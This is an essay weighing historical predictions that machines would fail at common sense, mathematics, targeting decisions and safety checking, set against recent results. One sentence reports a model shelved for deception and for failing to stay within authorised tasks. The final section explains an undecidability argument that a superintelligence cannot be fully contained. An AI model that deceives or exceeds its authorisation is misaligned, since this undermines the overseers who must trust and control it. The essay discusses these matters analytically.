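Terry Winograd, a prominent early AI researcher, wrote SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed English commands about a simulated world of coloured blocks. He later lost faith in this kind of AI, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. In one of their examples, somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the aubergine, which is true but useless to a thirsty person.

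Winograd and Flores argued that what people mean depends on a shared background of needs and habits that speakers can never fully spell out. In Denning's summary of their view, people interpret everything within such a background, while computers process symbols without regard to meaning. Winograd and Flores concluded that computers can't understand language. Rutgers University's *Creativity And Commitment* reproduces a passage in which they define understanding as "a commitment to carry out a dialog within the full horizons" of speaker and hearer.

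A program without the shared background should fail on sentences that depend on it, and Winograd had already supplied a test in 1972. In his example, councillors refuse to let protesters demonstrate because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the councillors, but would refer to the protesters if "feared" were changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about councillors and protests to tell who "they" are.

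In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs as a test, the Winograd schema challenge, and he published a fuller version with two colleagues in 2012. Changing one word reverses the answer, so a program that guesses from grammar alone gets about half the questions right. Genetic Literacy Project's *What does it mean for AI to ‘understand’?* (2022) describes the challenge as perhaps the best way to assess machine understanding. The winning program in the first competition, in 2016, scored only 58%. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni joked that a machine that couldn't tell what "it" referred to was unlikely to take over the world.

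According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's GPT-3 got nearly 90% of one set of Winograd schemas right in 2020, and by late 2021 other models had reached about 97% on another set, roughly the human level. In September 2021 a legal translator still cited the councillors example as proof that a computer can't resolve such sentences, because it is "not immersed in our complex world of experience" (Daemon (2021), in *The important question of what understanding is*).

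Two of the challenge's inventors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, accepted in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) that machines had beaten it, but denied that this showed machines had acquired common sense. Their objection had some merit, because models had learned from large parts of the internet, where some of the questions had appeared. Even so, the prediction that machines would fail on this kind of sentence has been wrong for years.

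### Knowing what to ignore

Common sense also means not wasting time on things that do not matter. The problem of getting a machine to do this grew out of a technical puzzle that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. In logic, a statement that moving a cup changes its position does not imply that the cup keeps its colour, so a programmer has to add that separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that a system with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N statements about what stays the same, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians have since found methods that need fewer statements, and the technical problem is more or less solved.

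Philosophers had a bigger problem in mind, which Dennett illustrates in *Cognitive Wheels* with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It is still doing so when the bomb explodes, having just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room and is still ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

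The argument is that acting sensibly requires picking out the relevant facts, but almost any fact could be relevant and nobody has time to check them all. Applying a rule for relevance would require knowing the context, recognising the context would require another judgement of relevance, and so on. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". A machine that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences should therefore either miss something important or never finish thinking. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem".

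Dennett did not conclude that the frame problem made AI impossible. He reasoned that it must have some solution, because people make midnight snacks without considering whether opening the refrigerator will cause a nuclear disaster, and he credited AI with discovering the problem. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that people also overlook consequences. Fodor answered that someone still had to explain how people, or machines, decide when to stop considering them.

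Fodor also gave a stricter argument against the theory that thinking is computation. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Fodor argued that computation can't explain this difference, because it responds only to the form of a symbol, and the form is the same in both plans. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor’s Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reply that this argument is self-defeating. Fodor assumes that a fixed feature of a thought must complicate every plan equally, but his own definitions allow the effect to vary between plans, just as a key with a fixed shape opens only some doors. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, thought Fodor's concerns were worth addressing but wrongly framed.

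A good test of the wider problem would put a machine in an unfamiliar situation without telling it what matters. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions, does roughly this. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, which objects matter and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Anyone who thought machines lacked common sense could have cited this result as strong evidence.

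That evidence held for eight months. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The table also includes ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles.

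| Test | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (different sets) | 58% in 2016 | About 97% in 2021 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% in May 2025 | 95.8% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% in March 2026 | 79% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | None | 100% in November 2026 |

These results contradict the prediction that machines can't find what is relevant in a new situation, but they don't show that machines can do it dependably. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell by about 30 points when it had to use the standard setup, so its performance depends heavily on how people connect it to the task. The games also contain far fewer irrelevant details than a kitchen does.

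### Can a machine have mathematical insight?

Lucas and Penrose expected machines to fall short in mathematics, where computers might seem strongest. They argued from Gödel's theorem that, for any machine, there is a sentence that its formal system can't prove but that a human mathematician can see is true.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found the main weakness by 1960. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. A machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent, and people are not especially good at seeing this. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. Nobody could simply look at a program as complicated as a modern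 AI system and see that it would never contradict itself.

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, compares such arguments with Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Mathematicians accept Turing's proof, but no argument that human thought is beyond computation has won similar agreement. Rapaport infers that there is no known logical reason why AI should fail to match human intelligence. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI will succeed.

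For decades, machines could check proofs and do long calculations but generally got stuck on problems that needed a new idea, as we would expect if they lacked mathematical insight. In October 2026, however, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems that it had given to a model, mostly with a single prompt. In November, AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

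In December Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude built an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

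The machines do make mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. This fits Turing's point that Gödel's theorem has no bearing on a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. The Lucas–Penrose argument no longer holds as a prediction about what machines can do in mathematics. It may still hold as a theory of the human mind, but nobody has found a mathematical task that people can do and that Gödel's theorem prevents machines from doing.

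### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement, a distinction related to his 1985 argument that a proof can't show that a program's model fits the world. Reckoning is calculation, including the pattern recognition that neural networks do. Judgement requires a commitment to the world itself. When someone with that commitment notices that her picture of a situation is wrong, she cares about the error and takes responsibility for correcting it. Smith argued that present AI systems only reckon, because nothing matters to them, and that people should not give them work that needs judgement. He did not claim that no machine could ever have judgement.

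If people can recognise judgement from behaviour, Smith's argument implies that a system that only reckons should do well while the situation fits its training, but carry on confidently when it no longer does, or ignore limits that a responsible person would respect. Recent models sometimes behave like this. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. But breaches of explicit rules became much rarer over the two years that Rabanser and colleagues studied. The evidence supports Smith about some present systems, but it cannot show whether better training will remove the failures.

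Other critics argue that machines lack understanding, however well they perform. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a man who follows written instructions for answering questions in Chinese might give perfect answers without understanding a word, and that a computer is in the same position. As Armstrong and colleagues note, Searle was clear that this puts no limit on what machines can do. He could say today that a machine can prove theorems without understanding them, and his claim would be the same. Bar-Hillel would have to change his claim to say this, because he gave an example of a sentence that he said no program would ever interpret correctly. So would Dreyfus, who said in 1984 that programs could not match experts.

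Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, claims that computation "cannot understand anything at all", which no test score could refute. But he also uses this claim to explain why AI systems make mistakes, and writes that there has been almost no progress in getting machines to carry knowledge from one domain to another. General-purpose models now translate contracts, write software and prove theorems, which contradicts his claim about progress.

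A machine's measured failure rate is the same whether or not the machine understands its task. If two translators each make one serious mistake in 1,000 pages, the client gets equally good work from both, even if only one of them understands the text. Understanding matters more when the client has seen only a few pages. People who can answer hard questions on a subject can usually answer easier ones, so a short examination is good evidence of a person's ability. It is weaker evidence of a machine's, because a machine trained to find tanks in photographs may have learned to detect shadows instead. This is a good reason to test machines more widely than people before trusting them with unfamiliar cases, but it does not show that they will fail.

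Responsibility is a separate matter. A doctor who makes a careless mistake can lose her licence, and fear of that may make her more careful. A program can't be punished this way, although the company that sells it can lose money. This difference affects who is held responsible for a failure more than how often failures happen. For most work, clear liability rules could settle who is responsible, but many people think no such rule would be enough when the decision is whether to kill someone in war.

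## Can a machine be trusted with the decision to attack?

Arms-control campaigners first asked this question about nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s a group of computer scientists in California founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) because they feared a computer error could start a nuclear war. Like Parnas, they argued that software fails in situations nobody foresaw. Thirty years later, opponents of robots that choose their own targets made a similar case. Some also argued that such weapons would be wrong even if they worked.

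### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on military AI and faster computers. The agency wanted a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

Three members of CPSR, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of the plan in 1984. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not anticipate. They considered this a fundamental limit on reliability and concluded that such systems should not make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

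People also make bad decisions when something unexpected happens, so the argument works only if machines would do worse. That was a safe assumption in 1984. DARPA's vehicle could follow a road slowly but had trouble with shadows, and the agency gave up on it before the end of the decade. Robotaxis now have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate, so machines can cope with many events that no programmer listed in advance. The assessment still holds, but only as a warning about decisions for which developers can't first collect experience comparable to the millions of miles that robotaxis have driven.

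### Launching missiles on a computer's warning

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Satellites can detect the launch within minutes, and radar can confirm it about halfway through the flight. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles in response to those signals, before any warhead has landed. Supporters wanted this option because accurate enemy missiles might otherwise destroy the country's missiles in their silos.

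*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) argued against trusting a machine with the decision to attack, using two recent false alarms. In one, at 1.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles approaching from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. But the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which supplied the data, had no sign of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different information. The duty officers cancelled the alert after about three minutes.

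Engineers traced the fault to one chip in a communications computer. To test the line, the computer constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros, and the messages carried none of the standard error checks.

Seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, a tape of a simulated attack had reached the live warning system by mistake. Ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert. Officers called off the alert because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A call about one of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to 1979 and reports that he was about to telephone the president when he learned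 the alarm was false. Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980 and says the computers were reporting 2,200 missiles.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system indicated five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the sensors.

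In each case people used knowledge that the computer did not have, as officers did when the moon rose over Greenland in 1960. Borning accepted that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. He worried about the same fault in a crisis, when officers would be more willing to believe a warning and each side might react to the other's alert. During the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports in a single night, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey that were actually a flock of swans.

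Borning argued that nobody could be confident enough that the warning system would work, because engineers could not test it with both sides on high alert. He did not try to prove that it would fail. The physicist Richard Garwin favoured a limited form of launch on warning that would have relied on satellites alone, without waiting for radar to confirm the attack. He had calculated the danger that a random signal would match the launch code by chance. Even at 1,000 random signals a minute, it would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but objected that it ignored everything else that could go wrong.

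Nobody has launched a nuclear missile at an enemy by accident, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The first missile-warning radar began work 66 years ago. By the formula for failure-free use, 66 years without an accidental launch show, with 95% confidence, only that such launches happen less than once every 22 years on average.

Even supporters of launch on warning did not think it could be absolutely reliable, according to Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*. Requiring a machine never to be wrong is usually unfair, but it seems reasonable when one error could kill hundreds of millions of people. People cannot meet that standard either, so the argument counts against letting any person or machine make the decision in minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, proposed that the United States wait 24 hours before retaliating.

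American governments kept the option of a prompt launch anyway, as the National Security Archive (2019) documents. As far as the public knows, neither side has let a computer launch missiles by itself, so the prediction that a fully automatic system would eventually start a war by mistake is untested. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

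### The case against killer robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding each time. In 2012, before anyone had built a fully autonomous weapon, several opponents called for a ban. The campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic did so in *Losing Humanity*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, and the philosopher Peter Asaro in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*.

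The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, so soldiers must be able to tell them from combatants. Sharkey gave three reasons for thinking that robots could not do this. Their sensors could detect a human being but little more. Programmers had no usable definition of a civilian, because one treaty relies on common sense and another defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lacked the common sense to manage without one. The Israeli Harpy, for example, dives onto any radar not on its list of friendly ones, but it cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or stands on the roof of a school.

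Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier would recognise her fear and hold his fire, but a robot might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. Human Rights Watch thought that understanding other people's intentions requires emotions, so no technical improvement would solve the problem.

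An attack on a genuine military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military advantage. Sharkey divided this judgement into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is limiting the harm, and software can help with it, for example by choosing a bomb that would kill 50 children in a nearby school instead of 200. The hard part is deciding whether to attack at all, which he argued only an accountable commander can do. Human Rights Watch imagined a robotic aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city just as a school bus appears. The aircraft would have to weigh the leader's importance that day against the lives of the children, and the law gives no formula for this.

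The opponents also asked who would answer for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot. It thought that blaming any of the first three would be difficult and arguably unfair, and nobody can punish a robot. The law would then neither deter such killings nor give the victims justice.

Asaro's main argument was that killing someone is legitimate only if a person has considered that use of force, with enough time, training and information to do so properly. Otherwise, he said, the killing is arbitrary, even if the machine makes no mistakes. Campaigners often put this in terms of dignity, arguing that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it ends.

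Asaro saw that arguments about what machines can do were vulnerable in a way that his was not. He wrote that unless opponents could show that machines *should* not make these decisions, they would be left wondering when clever programmers might show that machines *could*. Sharkey was also more careful than his conclusion suggests. He thought that robots might distinguish people in narrow circumstances within fifty years, and he only suspected that matching human soldiers "may be computationally intractable". He added in a footnote that he could not rule out a surprise. Human Rights Watch did make an in-principle claim, that even a machine with human-like intelligence would lack the necessary human qualities.

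### Better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replied that a robot needs only to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He points out in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that soldiers have a poor record, citing an army survey in which about a tenth of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly.

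A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until the target is clear, and it feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge. It also does not have to dismiss evidence that contradicts what it expects. Arkin blames this human failing for an incident in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

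Arkin had designed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He saw no fundamental scientific barrier to building robots that behave better than soldiers, and argued that using them might be a moral duty once they existed. But he expected them "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium in the meantime.

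Sharkey answered that the governor relied on another program, which nobody had written, to identify combatants, and could not detect that program's errors. This was a fair criticism of the prototype, but it did not show that nobody could ever write the missing program. Human Rights Watch replied that emotions also restrain soldiers, who may pity a civilian or refuse to fire on their own people. Both sides are right that emotions matter, but neither could show how often fear causes killings and mercy prevents them. Asaro rejected the comparison because he thought the law requires people to deliberate, not merely to make few mistakes.

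### What anyone has measured

Sharkey's doubts about machine vision were soon out of date. A few months after his article appeared, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Current models can usually recognise children with toy guns in ordinary photographs, although nobody gave them a definition of a child or a toy.

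AI systems still make the kind of mistake that Human Rights Watch feared. In October 2025 an AI camera system at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's crisp packet as a gun. Security staff checked the image, saw no gun and cancelled the alert, but armed police came anyway and handcuffed the student.

Few accuracy figures for military systems are public. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in one American army corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Pentagon's Maven system, which did much worse in snow. Models have improved greatly since then, but a tank is far easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes.

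High accuracy can also be misleading when most people are civilians. Suppose that 1,000 fighters are hiding in a city of 100,000 people, and that a machine classifies 99% of each group correctly. It identifies 990 of the fighters, but it also mistakes 990 of the 99,000 civilians for fighters, so half the people it labels as fighters are civilians.

The most detailed account of AI targeting in a recent war comes from +972 Magazine, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. They said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. A check of a sample reportedly found errors in about 10% of cases, or about 3,700 people if the sample was typical. Officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking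 intelligence.

According to the same officers, commanders had decided in advance to allow up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. The military disputed this too. If the officers were right, people, not a machine, had judged proportionality, and they had done so once for thousands of cases. Asaro had warned in 2012 that a person who approves a list of targets without time to think may be no better than an automaton.

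In Ukraine, many drones can steer themselves over the last stretch after a pilot has chosen the target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. A 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, put the success rate of attacks at 70–80% with this capability, up from 10–20% without it. These figures measure how often drones hit the targets their pilots chose, not whether a machine would have chosen the right ones.

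Automatic missile defences have a longer record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as missiles, and the operators had little time to question it.

None of this allows the comparison Arkin wanted. Researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers because they know how many miles each group drove and how many people were hurt. Nobody publishes how often soldiers correctly decide not to shoot, and the two sides in a war rarely agree on which of the dead were civilians. States must review their own new weapons, but according to a text on autonomous robots in a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, they do so in good faith, without outside inspection, and need not disclose the results.

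The prediction that machines will never distinguish civilians from combatants as well as soldiers do is therefore untested, although two of the reasons for it, poor sensors and the lack of a definition of a civilian, are now weak. The prediction about proportionality is also untested and would be harder to test, because experienced commanders disagree about such cases and there are no agreed answers to grade a machine against. An enemy would also try to deceive the machine, whereas photographs on the internet are generally not made to do so.

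### From "cannot" to "not yet reliable enough"

In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February its chief executive wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve those systems.

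Amodei's claim is much weaker than the one Human Rights Watch made in 2012, when it wrote that such weapons would "inherently lack" the human qualities they needed. He also doubted that they could match the judgement of trained troops, but only "without proper oversight". His claim is easier to defend because it concerns present models, but it will no longer hold if they improve enough. It is also hard to check because his statement gives no failure rate or threshold.

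The Pentagon's public reply was mostly about who should decide. Emil Michael, a senior official, accused Amodei of wanting to personally control the American military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which in effect bars defence contractors from doing business with it.

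Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in its favour in the summer. In September an appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By then the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to rehear the case. They complained that the Pentagon had not reconciled its demand for autonomous weapons with its commitment to obey international law (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The case is about the label, so a final ruling may not settle whether the models are reliable enough to choose targets.

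American policy had not ruled out autonomous weapons before this dispute either. Arkin described a 2012 Pentagon directive as close to a moratorium, but it allowed senior officials to approve such weapons. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Pentagon kept when it revised the directive in 2023. A commander could meet this requirement by exercising judgment when launching a weapon, without approving each target.

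States had meanwhile been discussing international rules on autonomous weapons for 13 years. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, most governments favoured a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Campaigners counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 21 November the governments agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft them, but the governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

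### If the machine never made a mistake

A robot that never mistook a civilian for a combatant would still kill civilians, because the law permits some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target. The families of the dead could ask who had decided that the target was worth those lives, and knowing that the robot was accurate would not tell them.

A legal rule might ensure that someone is responsible when a robot decides to attack. Arkin held that a human being must always bear the responsibility, as with other weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro and Sharkey had helped to found, similarly wanted the law to hold at least one person accountable for every such decision. A state could do this by making commanders answer for whatever their robots do. Human Rights Watch objected that this would be unfair, but that objection is strongest when nobody can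 predict what a robot will do, so greater reliability would weaken it. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars whom Sharkey quotes, replied that trials are only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would save civilians.

The argument from dignity does not depend on reliability. Asaro wrote that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a person in decisions about human rights. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* described the committee's position as a new principle, not something that law, philosophy or science could prove. Because the principle makes no prediction, none of the four verdicts applies to it, and it gives no grounds to expect that machines will fail.

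Accepting the principle can mean accepting more civilian deaths. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in capturing a town and robots would kill 50, the principle still forbids sending the robots. A reply to *Losing Humanity* on the website Lawfare argued that a ban in advance could itself weaken the rules that protect civilians. It is also unclear how much consideration soldiers now give the people they kill. A gunner who shells a wood at night decides to fire, but he may know nothing about the people in it.

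## Do mathematical theorems rule out checking AI for harmful behaviour?

Before giving a machine a dangerous job, people would benefit from a program that could read its code and determine whether the machine would ever do harm. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a closely related program cannot exist. Since the 1980s, researchers have used his theorem and later theorems based on it to argue that nobody can reliably detect computer viruses, contain a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any person) or make AI safe. The theorems are correct, but whether they apply to real machines depends on the premises used to link them to those machines.

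### The program that does the opposite

Some programs finish, and others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to tell, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will finish. Suppose a program called Checker always got this right. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that runs Checker on Contrary's own text, then loops for ever if Checker predicts that Contrary will finish and stops at once if Checker predicts that it will run for ever. Checker is wrong about Contrary either way, so no perfect Checker can exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly for every input.

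In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a program ever prints the letter X. If someone adds an instruction to print X at the end of a program that never prints it, the new program prints X exactly when the original would finish. A perfect X-detector would therefore solve the halting problem. The same reasoning applies if the added instruction harms someone, so no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will cause harm.

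Rice's theorem allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". It also allows one that is right about every program anybody has ever written. Arguments from the theorem to a conclusion about AI safety usually depend on the premise that a useful checker must give a correct yes or no for every conceivable program.

People often leave that premise out. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), for example, infers from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But a computer can predict the outcome of a program that counts to ten and stops. The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, and nobody has shown that people have such a method either.

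### Forty years of virus scanners

Fred Cohen, who did some of the first experiments with computer viruses, applied this reasoning to them. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by putting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a program that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. Any detector must be wrong about the program that uses it this way, so no detector can be right about every program.

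Cohen thought detection might still be useful. He pointed out that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, although no scheme can detect every virus. He suggested that users might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others.

Virus scanners compare files with patterns from known viruses and watch for suspicious behaviour. In laboratory tests, the leading products usually catch more than 99% of common malicious programs. They also make mistakes, as in April 2010, when an update to McAfee's scanner caused it to misidentify part of Windows as a virus and disable many thousands of computers. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and that people should redefine the problem and aim for what works in practice.

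Other tools get round Rice's theorem in different ways.

| Tool | What it checks | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Virus scanner | Whether a file is malicious | It raises some false alarms and misses some viruses |
| Termination prover | Whether a program always finishes | It sometimes answers "unknown" |
| Static analyser | Whether a program could, for example, divide by zero | It raises some false alarms |
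| Linux's eBPF verifier | Whether a small program is safe to run inside the system's kernel | It rejects some harmless programs |

A termination prover looks for a quantity that falls each time a program repeats a loop but cannot fall for ever, like the number in a countdown. If it finds one, the program must finish. If it finds none, the program may still finish, so the prover returns "unknown".

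A static analyser examines a program without running it, and tracks ranges instead of exact values. Suppose a lift must never exceed 3 metres a second. If the analyser calculates that the speed always lies between 0 and 2.5, it has proved that the lift stays within the limit. If it can only narrow the speed to between 0 and 4, it raises an alarm, although the real speed may never pass 2. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée proved that the main flight control program of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines long, contained no errors of certain common kinds.

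These compromises work best when the programmer cooperates. An engineer can simplify a program that the analyser can't handle, whereas a virus writer keeps changing a program until the scanner misses it. Scanner companies therefore have to update their products constantly. Virus detection was still worth attempting, even though Cohen's theorem holds.

### A "never" that lasted 34 years

Mathematicians have also tested how far exact answers can go. They use Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The "busy beaver" question asks for the longest time a machine with a given number of internal states can run on a blank tape before stopping. No program can answer it for every number of states, because those answers would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which no program can do. A machine still running after the longest possible time would never stop.

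In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that "It will never be proved" that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. An online group, most of whose members had no university post, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the computer-checked proof, which settles whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops.

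The group could not write one program to decide every case, so its members wrote many specialised ones that answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) explains this method. Most of the programs in the final proof work like a static analyser. None of the programs could decide thirteen of the machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of these machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine one step at a time.

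Larger machines can be much harder to analyse. In 2025, mathematicians still did not know whether some six-state machines stop. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so deciding whether it stops means settling a famous question about prime numbers. A 744-state machine likewise stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The usual axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, cannot settle whether one 748-state machine stops. Undecidability is therefore a real limit, but it does not show that a given program cannot be analysed.

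### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Rice's reasoning to AI. They considered a control program that stops a superintelligence whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Their proof uses a program that runs another program and then harms people, so it does harm only if the other program finishes. A perfect harm detector would therefore again solve the halting problem.

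They needed three assumptions to apply this to a superintelligence. It must be able to run any program that a Turing machine can run. Its input, the state of the world, must be able to contain any such program. And its programming language must include an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time. They concluded that "total containment" is impossible in principle. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), had called containment impossible, without the qualifier "total". The Max Planck Society's press release was broader still, with the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

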